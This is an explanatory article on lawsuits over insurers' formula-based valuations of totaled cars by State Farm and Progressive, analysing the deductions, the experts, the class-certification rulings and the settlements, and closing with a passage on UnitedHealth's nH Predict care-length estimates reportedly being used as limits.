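Ngethpharat, Kelley and Jama sued two State Farm companies in 2020. State Farm replied that the regulations define actual cash value as fair market value, and that a car's market price is the price after bargaining. Judge Marsha Pechman rejected this reading in November 2020, ruling that the insurer had to follow the specific methods in the regulation and that the regulation listed every permitted deduction. Negotiation was not on the list, so State Farm could not deduct for it. In May 2020, another federal ruling in Washington had reached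 the same conclusion about a different insurer.

State Farm also argued that the adjustment was a form of "weighting", which a neighbouring regulation allows when an insurer averages the prices of several cars. But its own expert wrote that weighting involves multiplication, while adjustments involve addition and subtraction. Pechman found that Autosource subtracted an amount from each price.

Her ruling made the damages easy to calculate. Paul Torelli, the policyholders' expert, used State Farm's claim files to find how much the adjustment had reduced each person's payment. He did not need to inspect the cars, examine Audatex's sales data or estimate how often buyers haggle. The average reduction was $751.19, according to Whitmore and colleagues, who say State Farm offered no expert evidence against his figures.

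Pechman certified the class in July 2021, but the court decertified it in May 2022 after an appeals ruling in a similar lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit restored the negotiation class in its 2024 *Jama* decision. In July 2025, the district court ordered State Farm to pay more than $54.6 million across the two class actions (Setty, 2025, *State Farm Ordered To Pay $54.6M Over Vehicle Valuations*). The court relied on "undisputed" evidence that the company had violated the state's Consumer Protection Act.

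A further trial on damages, without a jury, began on April 6, 2026. According to *State Farm Auto Insureds Seek To Triple $38M Win At Trial* (Riley, 2026), the policyholders asked the court to triple the $38.3 million it had awarded for the consumer protection violation, which would have brought this part of the award to $114.9 million.

It is unclear whether the judge agreed. In a later dispute over legal fees, the policyholders' lawyers asked for nearly $7 million and State Farm proposed $1.9 million. According to Law360's *State Farm Says Insureds' $7M Fee Bid Ignores Case Losses*, the company argued that the lawyers were ignoring the parts of the case they had lost. Those could include the request to triple the damages, or earlier losses such as the policyholders' failed attempt to restore a separate class that challenged State Farm's condition adjustment.

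### A wrong number or a forbidden deduction

The policyholders in Arkansas argued that State Farm's valuations were too low, and they needed appraisers, an economist and a costly reconstruction of Audatex's method to support this. The policyholders in Washington had to show only that the rules prohibited the adjustment and that State Farm had applied it. The adjustment would have been unlawful there even if it had accurately reflected how much buyers haggle.

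State Farm objected that this approach could compensate people who had lost nothing. Suppose a car advertised at $10,000 would have sold for $9,500, and the insurer deducts 5 percent and pays $9,500. The owner has received the car's market price but could still recover $500 in Washington. The objection is reasonable if the policy promises only the market price. But Washington's rule also makes valuations easier to check. An owner can verify an advertised price by looking it up or phoning the dealer, while a typical discount comes from data that only the vendor holds. Prohibiting the discount also removes a setting that an insurer or vendor could use to steer valuations.

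Such a rule covers only the deductions it prohibits. Washington allows "appropriate" condition adjustments, so the Ninth Circuit held that owners challenging those would need to show what the proper adjustment was for each car. An insurer that had to drop a 5 percent negotiation adjustment could deduct an extra 5 percent of each car's price for condition and pay the same amount as before. Owners would then have to prove that the new figure was wrong for each car.

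Many policyholders also live in states with looser rules. Tennessee, for instance, lets insurers use a database that produces "statistically valid fair market values", so an owner there has to challenge the statistics or get an independent valuation. Clippinger got an independent valuation because State Farm invoked her policy's appraisal procedure after she sued. State Farm's appraiser valued her minivan at $14,432, her own appraiser at about $17,757, and the court-appointed one at about $18,476. Her appraiser accepted the third figure, which made it binding, and State Farm paid her over $4,000 more, including tax.

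The appraised value was $3,986 above the original valuation, but the negotiation adjustment accounted for less than a quarter of that gap. If the appraisal was right, most of the shortfall came from the choice of comparable vans or the other adjustments, which Clippinger had accepted as sound in her lawsuit. The appraised value calls for caution, though, because the appraisers differed widely and State Farm's own appraiser came within $58 of Autosource's valuation. The Sixth Circuit ruled in April 2026 that Clippinger could not represent a class, partly because each car's value would need separate evidence of this kind.

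## Progressive and the projected sold adjustment

Progressive, which used a different vendor, Mitchell, also reduced its valuations of wrecked cars to account for haggling. In the State Farm cases, most of the specific criticism of Audatex's sales data came from the policyholders' allegations. Progressive, however, has acknowledged that until mid-2021 the firm that calculated its deduction discarded every sale in which the buyer paid the advertised price or more.

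### How Mitchell projects a sale price

Mitchell built its program, WorkCenter Total Loss, with the data company J.D. Power. The program searches for similar cars that dealers in the owner's area have recently sold or are advertising. It uses the sale price when one is available. Otherwise, it lowers the advertised price to an estimate of what a buyer would pay, a reduction labeled "projected sold adjustment" in the valuation report. It doesn't apply this reduction to cars at dealers known not to haggle. The program adjusts and averages the prices much as Autosource does, then corrects the average for the wrecked car's condition. Progressive subtracts the policyholder's deductible and offers the rest.

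J.D. Power calculates the size of the reduction in three steps, which St. Eve (2025) describes in *Heather Schroeder v. Progressive Paloverde Insurance Company*, an appeals court opinion in an Indiana case:

1. It takes a sample of cars for which it has both the advertised price and the sale price.
2. It removes the records it considers outliers.
3. It estimates sale prices from advertised prices, separately for each combination of make, model, year and market area.

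This is more detailed than Audatex's method, which, according to State Farm's policyholders, used a single percentage for each price band. But a mistake in the second step would affect the estimates for every make and model.

The deductions were often several hundred dollars per comparable car. One Illinois lawsuit involved two accidents in September 2020. Mitchell deducted $695 to $818 from the price of each car it compared with Normanda Holmes's, and $488 to $549 for each car it compared with Sherry Citchens-Wright's, according to Insurance Business' *Progressive escapes class action over total-loss vehicle valuation method*.

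As with State Farm, owners of cheap cars tended to lose a larger share of their car's value. The *Consolidated Amended Class Action Complaint* (2022) in the New York case lists deductions of 4.6 percent for one policyholder and 11.7 percent for another claimant, whose car a Progressive customer had hit. The dollar amounts imply that dealers were advertising comparable cars for about $22,000 to $29,000 in the first case and about $3,000 to $4,600 in the second. The only explanation these people received was a line on the last page of the valuation report saying that the adjustment was meant to "reflect consumer purchasing behavior".

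Misty Tanner, a policyholder in the Indiana case, disputed Progressive's valuation of her 2013 Chrysler. The adjustment had lowered it by $549, to $7,062. Progressive kept the adjustment but ran the program again without the three comparable cars that had the lowest adjusted prices. It then raised its offer by $500, nearly the whole deduction.

### The sales that J.D. Power left out

Policyholders in several states alleged that J.D. Power had removed the sales that contradicted its assumption about haggling, and the evidence for this is now strong. According to St. Eve, J.D. Power treats every sale above the advertised price as an outlier, and until mid-2021 it did the same with every sale at the advertised price. A J.D. Power representative testified that the company would have assumed such a record was either bad data or "an atypical negotiation between the dealer and consumer".

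Progressive acknowledged both exclusions in a brief to the Ninth Circuit. Judge Evan Wallach quoted the brief in his dissent in *Ambrosio v. Progressive Preferred Insurance Co* (Hawkins, 2025) and criticised the majority for describing the exclusion of above-list sales as something the policyholders merely alleged. The remaining dispute is about whether J.D. Power had good reasons for the exclusions and how much difference they made.

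Suppose dealers advertise ten similar cars at $20,000 each. Six sell for $20,000 and four sell for $19,000. The average discount on all ten cars is $400, or 2 percent. If an analyst removes the six full-price sales, the average discount on the remaining four is $1,000, or 5 percent. An insurer that deducts 5 percent would value a similar wrecked car at $19,000, although the ten cars sell for $19,600 on average.

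The filtered average measures how much buyers save when they get a discount, but not how often they get one. If nine of the ten cars had sold at full price and one for $19,000, the average discount would have been $100, or 0.5 percent, but the filtered figure would still be 5 percent. J.D. Power's old method removed every sale at the advertised price, so it could never have shown that most buyers pay that price.

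J.D. Power had a legitimate reason to remove some full-price sales. Mitchell does not apply the adjustment to cars at no-haggle dealers, so J.D. Power should exclude sales by those dealers when calculating it. If three of the six full-price sales in the example came from no-haggle dealers, the other seven cars would have an average discount of $571, or 2.9 percent. That is higher than the 2 percent average for all ten cars, but far below 5 percent.

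J.D. Power has used roughly this approach since mid-2021. It removes records from no-haggle dealers and no longer treats all other full-price sales as outliers, but it still excludes every sale above the advertised price.

Some of those records may be wrong, for instance if the recorded price includes fees. But errors can also make a sale price look too low, so removing only the high prices pushes the average down. Ingenix introduced a similar problem into its data when it deleted expensive medical bills without checking whether they were mistakes.

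The New York plaintiffs explained why some buyers pay more than the advertised price. They found a 2019 Honda Civic advertised at $23,970. The dealer's website showed that this price included $500 off for buyers who took the dealer's loan and $500 off for those who traded in a car. Anyone paying cash without a trade-in would have paid $24,970. Someone replacing a wrecked car usually has nothing to trade in, so these above-list sales may be especially relevant to policyholders. However, the plaintiffs gave only a few examples, which don't show how common such sales are.

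The remaining exclusion probably matters less than the old one if above-list sales are uncommon. Suppose one of the six full-price cars had instead sold for $20,500, and none of the ten dealers had a no-haggle policy. The average discount on all ten cars would be $350. J.D. Power's current rule would give $444, and its old rule would give $1,000.

### How much the exclusions mattered

The policyholders' expert in an Alabama case calculated that the adjustment averaged nearly 8 percent of a car's value, or more than $700. According to the judge's order in *Lauren Reynolds, et al. v. Progressive Direct Insurance Co., et al* (2024), the policyholders also said the gap between advertised and sale prices became "negligible" once full-price sales were included.

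For the average discount to fall from 8 percent to 1 percent, about seven in every eight cars would have to sell at the advertised price. That is possible if dealers rarely bargain, but it is a much stronger claim than saying that J.D. Power should have kept the full-price sales. The judge was deciding only whether the case could proceed as a class action, so he did not rule on whether the claim was true.

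The size of the error would also vary between car models. The old filter would greatly exaggerate the average discount on a model if nine in ten of its buyers pay full price, but would make little difference if nine in ten bargain. This variation is one reason St. Eve and other appeals judges have refused to let policyholders sue as a group.

### What the policyholders' experts could show

Before an expert can testify in federal court, the judge must check that the expert is qualified and used a reliable method. The most detailed ruling on the policyholders' experts is *Freeman v. Progressive Direct Insurance Company* (2024), from the U.S. District Court for the District of South Carolina.

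Two of these experts were Kirk Felix, the dealership consultant who was also an expert in *Chadwick*, and Todd Caputo, who had run several used-car dealerships. Like Clippinger in Tennessee, they said online competition had largely ended haggling. They accepted that some cars sell for less than advertised, but said this often has little to do with the car's value. For example, a dealer may give a friend a discount, or take $1,000 off a car and earn it back on the loan.

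The court allowed Felix and Caputo to testify about the market and to say that a deduction for haggling does not fit current practice, but it barred them from giving opinions on Mitchell's method. Felix had never used the software or looked at the data behind the adjustment, and Caputo had not heard of Mitchell's valuations before the case. These limits seem right, because long experience with dealers is good evidence of how they set prices but cannot establish the average discount on millions of cars.

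Jason Merritt, the appraiser who also testified against State Farm, argued that Mitchell's method was sound except for this deduction. He said appraisers adjust advertised prices only for differences they can observe and document, such as mileage. Progressive objected that he did not know how Mitchell calculated the adjustment. The court admitted his testimony anyway, because his opinion rested on standard appraisal practice, not Mitchell's data. His testimony helps show whether Progressive followed that practice, but it doesn't show what buyers pay.

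Jeffrey Martin, a statistician, tried to measure this directly. He obtained dealers' online advertisements from one company and records of completed sales from another, which had collected them from state motor vehicle departments. He matched the two by vehicle identification number and calculated the ratio of sale price to advertised price, with and without outliers. His data covered Ohio, Texas and Virginia from 2018 to 2021. The court found his results consistent with what Felix and Caputo had said about the market.

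Progressive objected that Martin's sale prices might include fees and other costs, which would hide discounts. If a buyer negotiates $500 off a $20,000 car and then pays $500 in fees, a record of the total would look like a full-price sale. The policyholders answered with a declaration from Jeremiah Kuntz, a former director of vehicle titling and registration in Texas, who said the prices reported there exclude dealer fees, taxes and extended warranties. The court admitted Martin's analysis and left this dispute for trial.

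Martin's study comes closest to an independent benchmark because it did not use Progressive's data or method. Its use in this case is limited because none of his three states was South Carolina and Kuntz's explanation covered only the Texas records.

### Progressive's evidence

Progressive argued that the adjustment reflects a "common-sense reality" that many used cars sell for less than their advertised price. The policyholders' experts accepted that some do, and Holmes, one of the Illinois plaintiffs, testified that she thought it was acceptable for Mitchell to allow for negotiation. This supports making some deduction, but not calculating it only from cars that sold at a discount.

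In South Carolina, Progressive also argued that the adjustment may have "sometimes underpredicted" what particular cars sold for, but that nobody had shown it always did. Niemeyer (2025) reports this argument in *Lynn Freeman v. Progressive Direct Insurance Company*, the opinion that later reversed the South Carolina court's class certification. Any average will be too low for some cars and too high for others. The complaint about J.D. Power's filter is more serious because the filter would make the average itself too low.

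In the Georgia case, Progressive's economist compared the adjustment with the actual ratio of sale prices to advertised prices. The judge excluded this study, then reversed that decision in September 2024, according to Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights-February 2025* (2025). The judge concluded that the jury should decide whether the economist's data had improperly left out certain sales. If his data omitted full-price sales, as J.D. Power's had, the study would be a poor test of the adjustment because both figures would contain the same error.

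The judge also let the economist refer to published price guides. Progressive used such guides elsewhere to argue that its valuations were fair even with the deduction. In the Arizona case, it showed that Mitchell had valued at least two policyholders' cars higher than other sources would have. That is evidence about those two policyholders, but far too little to show that Progressive's valuations were accurate in general. The policyholders' expert had also testified that the guides do not account for an individual car's characteristics.

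Progressive said that New York's insurance department had approved Mitchell's software. State rules require an approved database to produce "statistically valid fair market values", so the approval counts in Progressive's favour. It would be stronger evidence if the department had known that J.D. Power was excluding full-price sales and had tested the effect, but it is unclear whether the department did either.

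The policyholders also made some weak comparisons. The New York complaint points out that Progressive did not use the adjustment in California or Washington. But Washington's rules prohibit deductions for haggling, so the adjustment's absence there is not evidence of whether the percentages were accurate elsewhere. The complaint also alleges that CCC, Mitchell's main competitor, uses advertised prices without this deduction. This shows that an insurer can value cars without the deduction, but it doesn't show which vendor's results are closer to market value.

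### The Georgia and New York settlements

Progressive settled two large cases before a jury could decide between these experts. In February 2024, the judge in the Georgia case ruled that the policyholders had enough evidence to go to trial, according to Law360's *Brown et al v. Progressive Mountain Insurance Company et al*. The two sides settled for $43 million a few days before the trial was due to start.

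The *Plaintiffs' Brief in Support of Motion for Final Approval* (2025) puts the Georgia class at 151,485 people and the settlement at about 49 percent of the damages the class could have won. This implies total damages of about $88 million, or $580 per person. The lawyers asked for $14.3 million in fees. Top Class Actions estimated that the average payment would be $173. Members did not have to submit a claim form, so many more of them should receive money than in settlements that require one. The court scheduled the final approval hearing for May 15, 2025.

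The New York case settled for $48 million after mediation that began less than a month before trial. Carrier Management (2024) reported that the class had 93,000 members and that the total was about 54 percent of their alleged damages plus interest. After lawyers' fees and expenses, about $31.3 million would remain, or roughly $335 per member. A federal judge approved the settlement in March 2025, according to Insurance Journal. Progressive denied any wrongdoing.

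Autobody News' *Progressive Settles New York Lawsuit Over Total Loss Payments* gives a much lower figure for the New York settlement, "nearly $14 million". The same article lists nearly $13.5 million in lawyers' fees and $343,000 in expenses, which add up to about $13.8 million, so the lower figure appears to be the lawyers' share rather than the whole settlement.

The lawyers in Georgia calculated damages by removing the adjustment completely, so the 49 percent figure is accurate only if the correct deduction was zero. In the example of the ten cars, their method would put the loss at $1,000, but if the correct deduction were 2 percent, the loss would be $600. A settlement of $490 would then cover about 82 percent of the loss, before lawyers' fees. So if buyers do bargain a little, the Georgia settlement covered more than 49 percent of the true loss.

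### Whether the formula changed

The one confirmed change to the formula came before both settlements. J.D. Power began including full-price sales in about July 2021, the month policyholders filed the New York lawsuit. J.D. Power's reason is unclear, though the timing might suggest that litigation prompted the change.

The settlements do not appear to have changed the formula. The policyholders' lawyers described a cash fund in their summary of the Georgia terms and mentioned no change to how Progressive values cars. A new *Class Action Complaint* (2024), from December of that year, still accused Progressive of excluding sales that "undercut its false hypothesis". In July 2025, after the New York court had approved its settlement, St. Eve wrote that J.D. Power still classified all above-list sales as outliers. A footnote in Wallach's dissent suggests that the newer data include these sales,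 but his main text and Progressive's brief agree with St. Eve.

J.D. Power could measure the effect of the 2021 change by calculating the adjustment for one month's sales under both the old and new rules. This would be more reliable than comparing valuations from before and after July 2021, because the used-car market may have changed in the meantime. Adding the above-list sales and calculating the adjustment a third time would show how much the remaining exclusion lowers payments.

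## Whether one formula can prove that thousands were underpaid

J.D. Power's practice of discarding full-price sales would have made Progressive's deduction too large on average. But Progressive promised each policyholder the actual cash value of their own car, and a formula whose valuations are too low on average can still be right for many cars. For this reason, most federal appeals courts that have ruled on the question since 2022 have refused to let policyholders sue as a group for damages over such deductions.

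### How a biased formula can still pay some people enough

Suppose an insurer values thousands of cars, each worth $10,000. A deduction that should be zero takes 5 percent off every valuation, so the average payment is $9,500. The valuations also contain random errors, because no formula captures everything that affects a car's price. If these errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percent, the insurer underpays about 69 percent of the owners. The other 31 percent receive at least what their cars were worth, because a random error in their favour offsets the deduction.

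The share of underpaid owners depends on the size of the random errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, the insurer would underpay about 98 percent of owners. If the standard deviation is 20 percent, it would underpay about 60 percent of them, and even with an unbiased formula it would underpay half.

A judge can also compare each payment with what the same formula would have produced without the deduction. By that measure, every owner lost $500, including those who received more than their car was worth. Judges disagree largely because they use different comparisons.

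Paying every owner $500 would return the right total but would not match individual losses. The 31 percent who had already received enough would get a windfall, another 19 percent would recover their whole loss, and the remaining 50 percent would still have less than their cars were worth.

### Lara and Jama

The Ninth Circuit's *Lara v. First Nat'l Ins. Co. of America* (2022) concerned condition adjustments that the vendor CCC made for insurers in the Liberty Mutual group. CCC first made a standard deduction for privately owned cars, then considered the wrecked car's condition before the accident. If the car had been in excellent shape, CCC cancelled the deduction and sometimes added to the price.

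The policyholders argued that Liberty had broken Washington's insurance rules by failing to itemise or explain the deduction, which made it impossible to verify. The court agreed that the legality of the adjustment was the same question for everyone. But it also agreed with the trial judge that each policyholder had to prove a loss, which depended on the car. A $300 deduction would leave an owner underpaid if the car's condition justified only $100, but not if the car was worn enough to justify $500. The proposed class also included people who had negotiated a higher offer or obtained an appraisal.

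An unexplained deduction may still be accurate, but owners who cannot see how CCC calculated it will struggle to show that it is wrong. The Ninth Circuit said that enforcing the rule was up to Washington's insurance commissioner, whose office had received Lara's complaint and chosen not to pursue it.

*Lara* led the trial court to decertify the classes suing State Farm in Washington. When the Ninth Circuit restored one of them in *Jama* two years later, it relied on two differences from *Lara*. The class included only owners who were paid the exact figure in the valuation report, and because Washington prohibited deductions for haggling, each owner was underpaid by exactly the amount deducted.

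The court did not restore the class that challenged State Farm's condition adjustment, but it said an individual owner could still use the valuation report and the size of the disputed deduction as evidence of a loss.

Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that *Jama* contradicted *Lara* because an owner could have received the full value of a car even if one step in the calculation was unlawful. This is arithmetically correct, since a report that overvalued a car by 10 percent would more than make up for a 5 percent deduction. The majority answered that State Farm itself had used the reports as a proper measure of value and had submitted evidence of their accuracy. The majority therefore compared the payments with the same reports without the unlawful step.

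### The 2025 rulings for Progressive

Most states have no such prohibition. Policyholders there have brought many similar lawsuits against insurers including Progressive, State Farm, USAA and Allstate, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Appeals Court Decertifies SC Class Action on Undervalued Totaled Vehicles* (2025). Between July and September 2025, four federal appeals courts ruled that Progressive's policyholders could not sue as a class, though an Ohio appeals court ruled that they could.

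The Third Circuit's *Leon Drummond v. Progressive Specialty Insurance Co* (2025) came first. In Pennsylvania, Progressive averaged Mitchell's valuation with one from NADA, a used-car price guide. The projected sold adjustment lowered the market value by 6.7 percent on average but applied only to Mitchell's half of the calculation.

Suppose a car is worth $10,000. Mitchell would value it correctly without the adjustment, which lowers the figure by 6.7 percent to $9,330. The price guide gives $10,700. The average of the two values is $10,015, so Progressive has paid enough even though the adjustment cost the owner $335. The court thought this could happen often, because Progressive's expert had sworn that it was not uncommon for the guide's value to be higher than Mitchell's. That testimony helps Progressive on the class question, but it could also be a sign that Mitchell's values are too low.

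The Third Circuit had taken a similar approach in a 2024 lawsuit against GEICO. An upward adjustment had completely offset the deduction the policyholders were challenging, so they had lost nothing and could not sue.

In the Indiana case, the Seventh Circuit held that the policy allowed the adjustment as long as the final payment matched the car's actual cash value. Only individual claims remained, according to *Seventh Circuit reverses Progressive class action on auto claim payouts* in Insurance Business. In the Arizona case, Hawkins distinguished *Jama* because neither the policy nor state law prohibited the adjustment. The opinion added that it would seem to violate due process to stop Progressive from showing that particular owners had received enough.

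In the South Carolina case, Lynn Freeman owed about $30,000 on a Chevrolet that Progressive valued at $20,531.63. Her "gap" insurance paid off the rest of the loan, so a higher valuation would not have left her with more money. Niemeyer concluded that she had suffered no injury. He also held that Progressive's use of the adjustment was "essentially irrelevant" to whether it had broken the contract, because the contract promised a value and did not specify a method.

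Judge Nicole Berner dissented on both points. She argued that if Progressive had paid too little, it still owed Freeman the money, even if Freeman would have to pass it on to the gap insurer. Berner compared Freeman to someone who has a borrowed item stolen and can sue the thief even though the item must go back to its owner.

Berner pointed out that Mitchell's program already accounted for mileage, condition and the other features that the majority wanted a court to examine car by car. Freeman's experts accepted all of that and disputed only the projected sold adjustment. If they were right, the adjustment always pushed the payment below the car's actual cash value, and if they were wrong, everyone's claim failed. Berner also thought the majority had misread the class definition, which covered only people whose payments were based on Mitchell's initial report and so excluded those who had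 negotiated or sought an appraisal.

This argument is sound if the rest of the program gives the right value for every car. It is much weaker if the program is right only on average, because random errors could mean that some owners were paid enough despite the adjustment. The experts' approval of the other steps supports the method in general, but it can't show that the method was exactly right for thousands of individual cars. In November 2025, the full Fourth Circuit declined to review Niemeyer's decision.

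### The full Sixth Circuit divides

The closest vote came in Clippinger's lawsuit against State Farm over about 90,000 vehicles in Tennessee. In 2025, a three-judge panel upheld the class, with Murphy dissenting. The full court reheard the case and reversed the result by ten votes to seven in April 2026. Murphy wrote for the majority and Judge Julia Gibbons for the dissenters.

The majority assumed that the whole class shared one question, whether State Farm's negotiation adjustment matched how the used-car market works. An average discount is the same number for everyone, and statistics or expert testimony could establish it. But State Farm had promised to pay actual cash value, which Tennessee law equates with fair market value, and nothing in its policy ruled out the adjustment.

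The answer about the market would therefore not decide any individual claim, and somebody would still have to value each of the 90,000 cars. If a jury found the adjustment too large, State Farm could still use a price guide or an appraiser to show that a particular owner had received enough. It might also find that the buyers of the comparable cars had negotiated larger discounts than the adjustment assumed. An owner could still prove that State Farm had undervalued a particular car for some other reason, even if the jury found the adjustment accurate.

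The trial judge had tried to avoid this by rerunning every valuation report without the adjustment. Murphy objected that the method would stop State Farm from using any other evidence of a car's value. Federal law does not allow a procedural rule, such as the one for class actions, to take away a party's legal rights, and the Supreme Court has rejected what it calls "Trial by Formula".

The majority also thought the formula could underpay owners such as Clippinger, who received about $4,000 through appraisal, far more than the formula would have given her. She resembles the 50 percent in the earlier example who would still be underpaid after the deduction was refunded.

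Gibbons replied that State Farm's witnesses had agreed the report correctly accounted for each car's features. Clippinger accepted everything in the report except the negotiation adjustment, so removing that adjustment would give the right value. State Farm had chosen this method for the whole class, and Gibbons did not think it should escape liability by saying it could have used another.

The dissent also answered the Third Circuit's point that other adjustments might offset the deduction. Suppose a car's excellent condition justifies adding $600, and the insurer adds it but also improperly deducts $500. The owner is still $500 short, because the $600 was due anyway. This reply is convincing when the increase is justified, but not when the $600 is a mistake, because the owner then receives $100 more than the car was worth.

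State law can determine whether such mistakes count against a homeowner's claim. In *Hicks*, an earlier Sixth Circuit case, Kentucky homeowners challenged a labour deduction State Farm made when valuing damage to their homes. The court allowed a class because Kentucky law treated any overestimate elsewhere in the calculation as an error in the homeowner's favour, which State Farm could not take back. Murphy found no similar rule in Tennessee. Under such a rule, the 31 percent in the example who received enough by luck could also claim their $500.

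The dissenters thought the case would be manageable despite individual questions. They pointed to *Chadwick*, the Arkansas case against State Farm, where the judge expected any individual hearings to take about two weeks, with magistrate judges helping. They also warned that the majority's approach would protect even an absurd valuation method. State Farm had conceded that policyholders might be unable to sue as a class even if an insurer chose its valuations by throwing darts.

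The dart example shows a problem with the majority's approach. Valuing cars by throwing darts would overpay some owners and underpay others, so a court would have to examine each car to find out who lost money. An insurer can therefore defeat a class more easily when its formula is less reliable, because it is harder to show that the formula harmed everyone. But the majority was right that proof of bias in the formula isn't enough to identify the underpaid owners.

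### Whether an appraisal can replace a lawsuit

State Farm argued that appraisals would resolve these disputes more efficiently than a class action. The majority did not need to decide that question. Under State Farm's policy, the owner and the company each hire an appraiser, and those two choose a third. A value that any two of them agree on is binding. Each side pays for its own appraiser and half the cost of the third.

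In a concurring opinion, Judge John Bush imagined State Farm spending "tens of millions of dollars" on appraisal fees for the whole class. Divided among 90,000 cars, $20 million to $90 million comes to about $220 to $1,000 each. Because the policy splits the costs evenly, an owner would probably pay a similar amount. Bush's figure is a rough guess, not evidence of actual fees, but the loss is often about the same size. State Farm's negotiation adjustment averaged $751 in Washington, and Progressive's came to about $580 per person in Georgia.

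Owners also do not know beforehand whether the insurer undervalued their car. In the example of the $10,000 cars, an owner who paid $500 for a perfectly accurate appraisal would gain $500 on average, just enough to cover the fee. For 31 percent of owners, the appraisal would show that the offer was already high enough. Because the result is binding, some of them could end up with less than the insurer first offered. It would therefore be sensible for most owners to accept the offer, and the insurer would keep the average underpayment of $500.

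Berner similarly said in a footnote that the cost of an appraisal would discourage policyholders from using one. Progressive's lawyer acknowledged to the court that its policy did not require an appraisal. In Clippinger's case, the trial judge found that the negotiation adjustment forced customers either to accept less than their car was worth or to pay for an appraisal.

After State Farm demanded an appraisal and paid Clippinger the difference, it argued that her lawsuit was over because she no longer had an injury. The trial judge disagreed because Clippinger had still had to pay appraisal costs. If State Farm's argument had succeeded, the company could have ended a challenge to its formula by paying one person, without changing anyone else's valuation.

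Bush accepted that few people would bring a case of their own. They would have to find their old claim papers, work out the car's value, gather evidence and probably present it to a jury without a lawyer. Bush argued that this counted against the class, because under the majority's approach its members would have to do much of the same work to prove their damages. But if a court refuses a class, these difficulties will usually keep people who lost a few hundred dollars from pursuing their claims.

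Bush also feared that a class could cost State Farm "hundreds of millions" on top of the appraisal fees, and that policyholders would face higher premiums. If Clippinger's result were typical, $4,000 for each of 90,000 cars would come to $360 million, and much of the extra cost would be money that appraisers had found State Farm owed. Premiums might well rise if insurers had to pay it, but if they didn't, people with wrecked cars would bear the cost of keeping everyone else's premiums low.

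### What a refusal leaves undecided

None of these appeals courts found that the deductions were accurate. The Sixth Circuit's majority said that Clippinger could not represent the class even if she was right about the used-car market. Progressive and State Farm won because the courts decided that thousands of claims did not belong in one lawsuit, but the quality of their sales data remained in dispute.

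The decisions that favoured policyholders also do not show that the deductions were wrong. In April 2024, a federal judge in Alabama certified a class against Progressive, reasoning that removing the adjustment from each valuation could establish both liability and damages. The Eleventh Circuit declined to hear an early appeal that June, according to Alston & Bird's *Insurance Insights* (2024). Gibbons listed similar refusals by the Second, Eighth and Tenth Circuits. A court that declines an early appeal has not ruled on the formula either.

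Progressive paid $48 million to settle with its New York policyholders, whose class had survived an attempted appeal. Policyholders in Pennsylvania challenged the same kind of adjustment from the same vendor, but after *Drummond* they could no longer recover as a class. These procedural decisions led to very different outcomes, but the difference is not evidence that Progressive's valuations were more accurate in Pennsylvania.

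Better statistics would not remove the difficulty. In the example of the $10,000 cars, accurate appraisals of 400 randomly chosen cars would measure the average error to within about 1 percentage point, so a 5 percent bias would be obvious. But for an owner whose car was not appraised, the study would show only a 69 percent chance of underpayment. If a court treated those odds as proof for a class of 90,000 owners, it would also compensate about 28,000 who had been paid enough.

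A court could order an insurer to stop using the formula without anyone having to identify the underpaid owners. The majority in *Clippinger* left open whether policyholders could bring a class action for such an order instead of damages. They would need to show that the adjustment was inaccurate in general, which statistical evidence can establish. An order would not compensate anyone for past losses, and it would have come too late to stop State Farm's negotiation adjustment, since the company stopped using Audatex in 2021. It would be more useful against an insurer that still makes such a deduction.

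## UnitedHealth and nH Predict: a prediction used as a target

The car owners alleged that a formula's average was wrong, but an accurate average can also leave people short if staff treat it as the most anyone should receive. Journalists reported in 2023 that UnitedHealth had pushed employees to use nH Predict in roughly this way. The program estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth denies using it to refuse care. Two families sued that November, and the case is still in progress.

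The lawsuit concerns Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so an insurer that spends less on care generally keeps more. In 2022, traditional Medicare paid about $14,650 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and $1,907 for 30 days of home visits, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). Private insurers negotiate their own rates, but they probably also save a lot when a patient goes home early.

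### A number of days instead of a price

A skilled nursing facility provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, for example after a broken hip. nH Predict compares a new patient with similar past patients in a database of about six million people, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). It estimates how many days the patient will stay, how much function they will regain, how much therapy and help at home they will need, and how likely they are to return to hospital. The program's maker, naviHealth, began managing this kind of care for UnitedHealth's insurance business in July 2019. A UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in May 2020, so the company that makes the program and the insurer that uses it belong to the same group.

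Colossus and Autosource produce a figure for what the insurer might pay, while nH Predict's estimate doesn't determine what the insurer owes. Medicare covers a stay if, among other conditions, the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only a skilled nursing facility can provide. A patient who still meets those conditions on day 25 is still entitled to care, even if similar patients went home on day 18. An insurer could therefore influence coverage decisions without changing the program, by having staff treat the estimate as a limit.

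### How an accurate prediction can cut care

Suppose five patients with similar records turn out to need 8, 12, 16, 20 and 34 days of care, an average of 18, and the program predicts 18 days for each of them. If the insurer stops paying after day 18, the first three patients are unaffected, but the other two lose coverage for 2 and 16 days. Although the prediction was exactly right on average, the insurer pays for 72 days instead of 90, a cut of 20 percent, because the limit shortens long stays without lengthening short ones.

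Comparing the prediction with the actual stays would not reveal the problem, because the average stay is now 14.4 days and the prediction appears to have been too high. If an analyst added these stays to the database and based the next prediction on them, the prediction would fall to 14.4 days, and using that as a limit would cut the average stay to 12.6 days. Low settlements can lower Colossus's values in the same way. It is unclear whether naviHealth has updated nH Predict with stays that its own decisions shortened.

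### Reports of a 1 percent target

The main evidence of a target comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman, reporters at the health news site STAT. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, summarises their account of internal naviHealth documents. The company reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, and employees who missed it risked discipline. The Senate subcommittee also cited the reporters when it said that UnitedHealthcare had set goals requiring reviewers to follow the algorithm closely.

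One percent of an 18-day prediction is about four hours. Even insurers that pressed adjusters to stay within the Colossus range left them far more room for judgment. If naviHealth applied the target to each stay, it would have worked much like the limit in the example.

The target may instead have applied to an average over many patients, so that long stays could offset short ones. If patients' needs vary as much as in the example, the average for 100 patients would still fall within 1 percent of a perfectly accurate prediction only about one time in six. Meeting the target reliably by chance would take roughly 9,500 patients. An employee with a smaller caseload would have to change some patients' stays to meet it reliably, and patients who have recovered are unlikely to remain in a nursing facility to raise the average.

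### What the Senate investigation found

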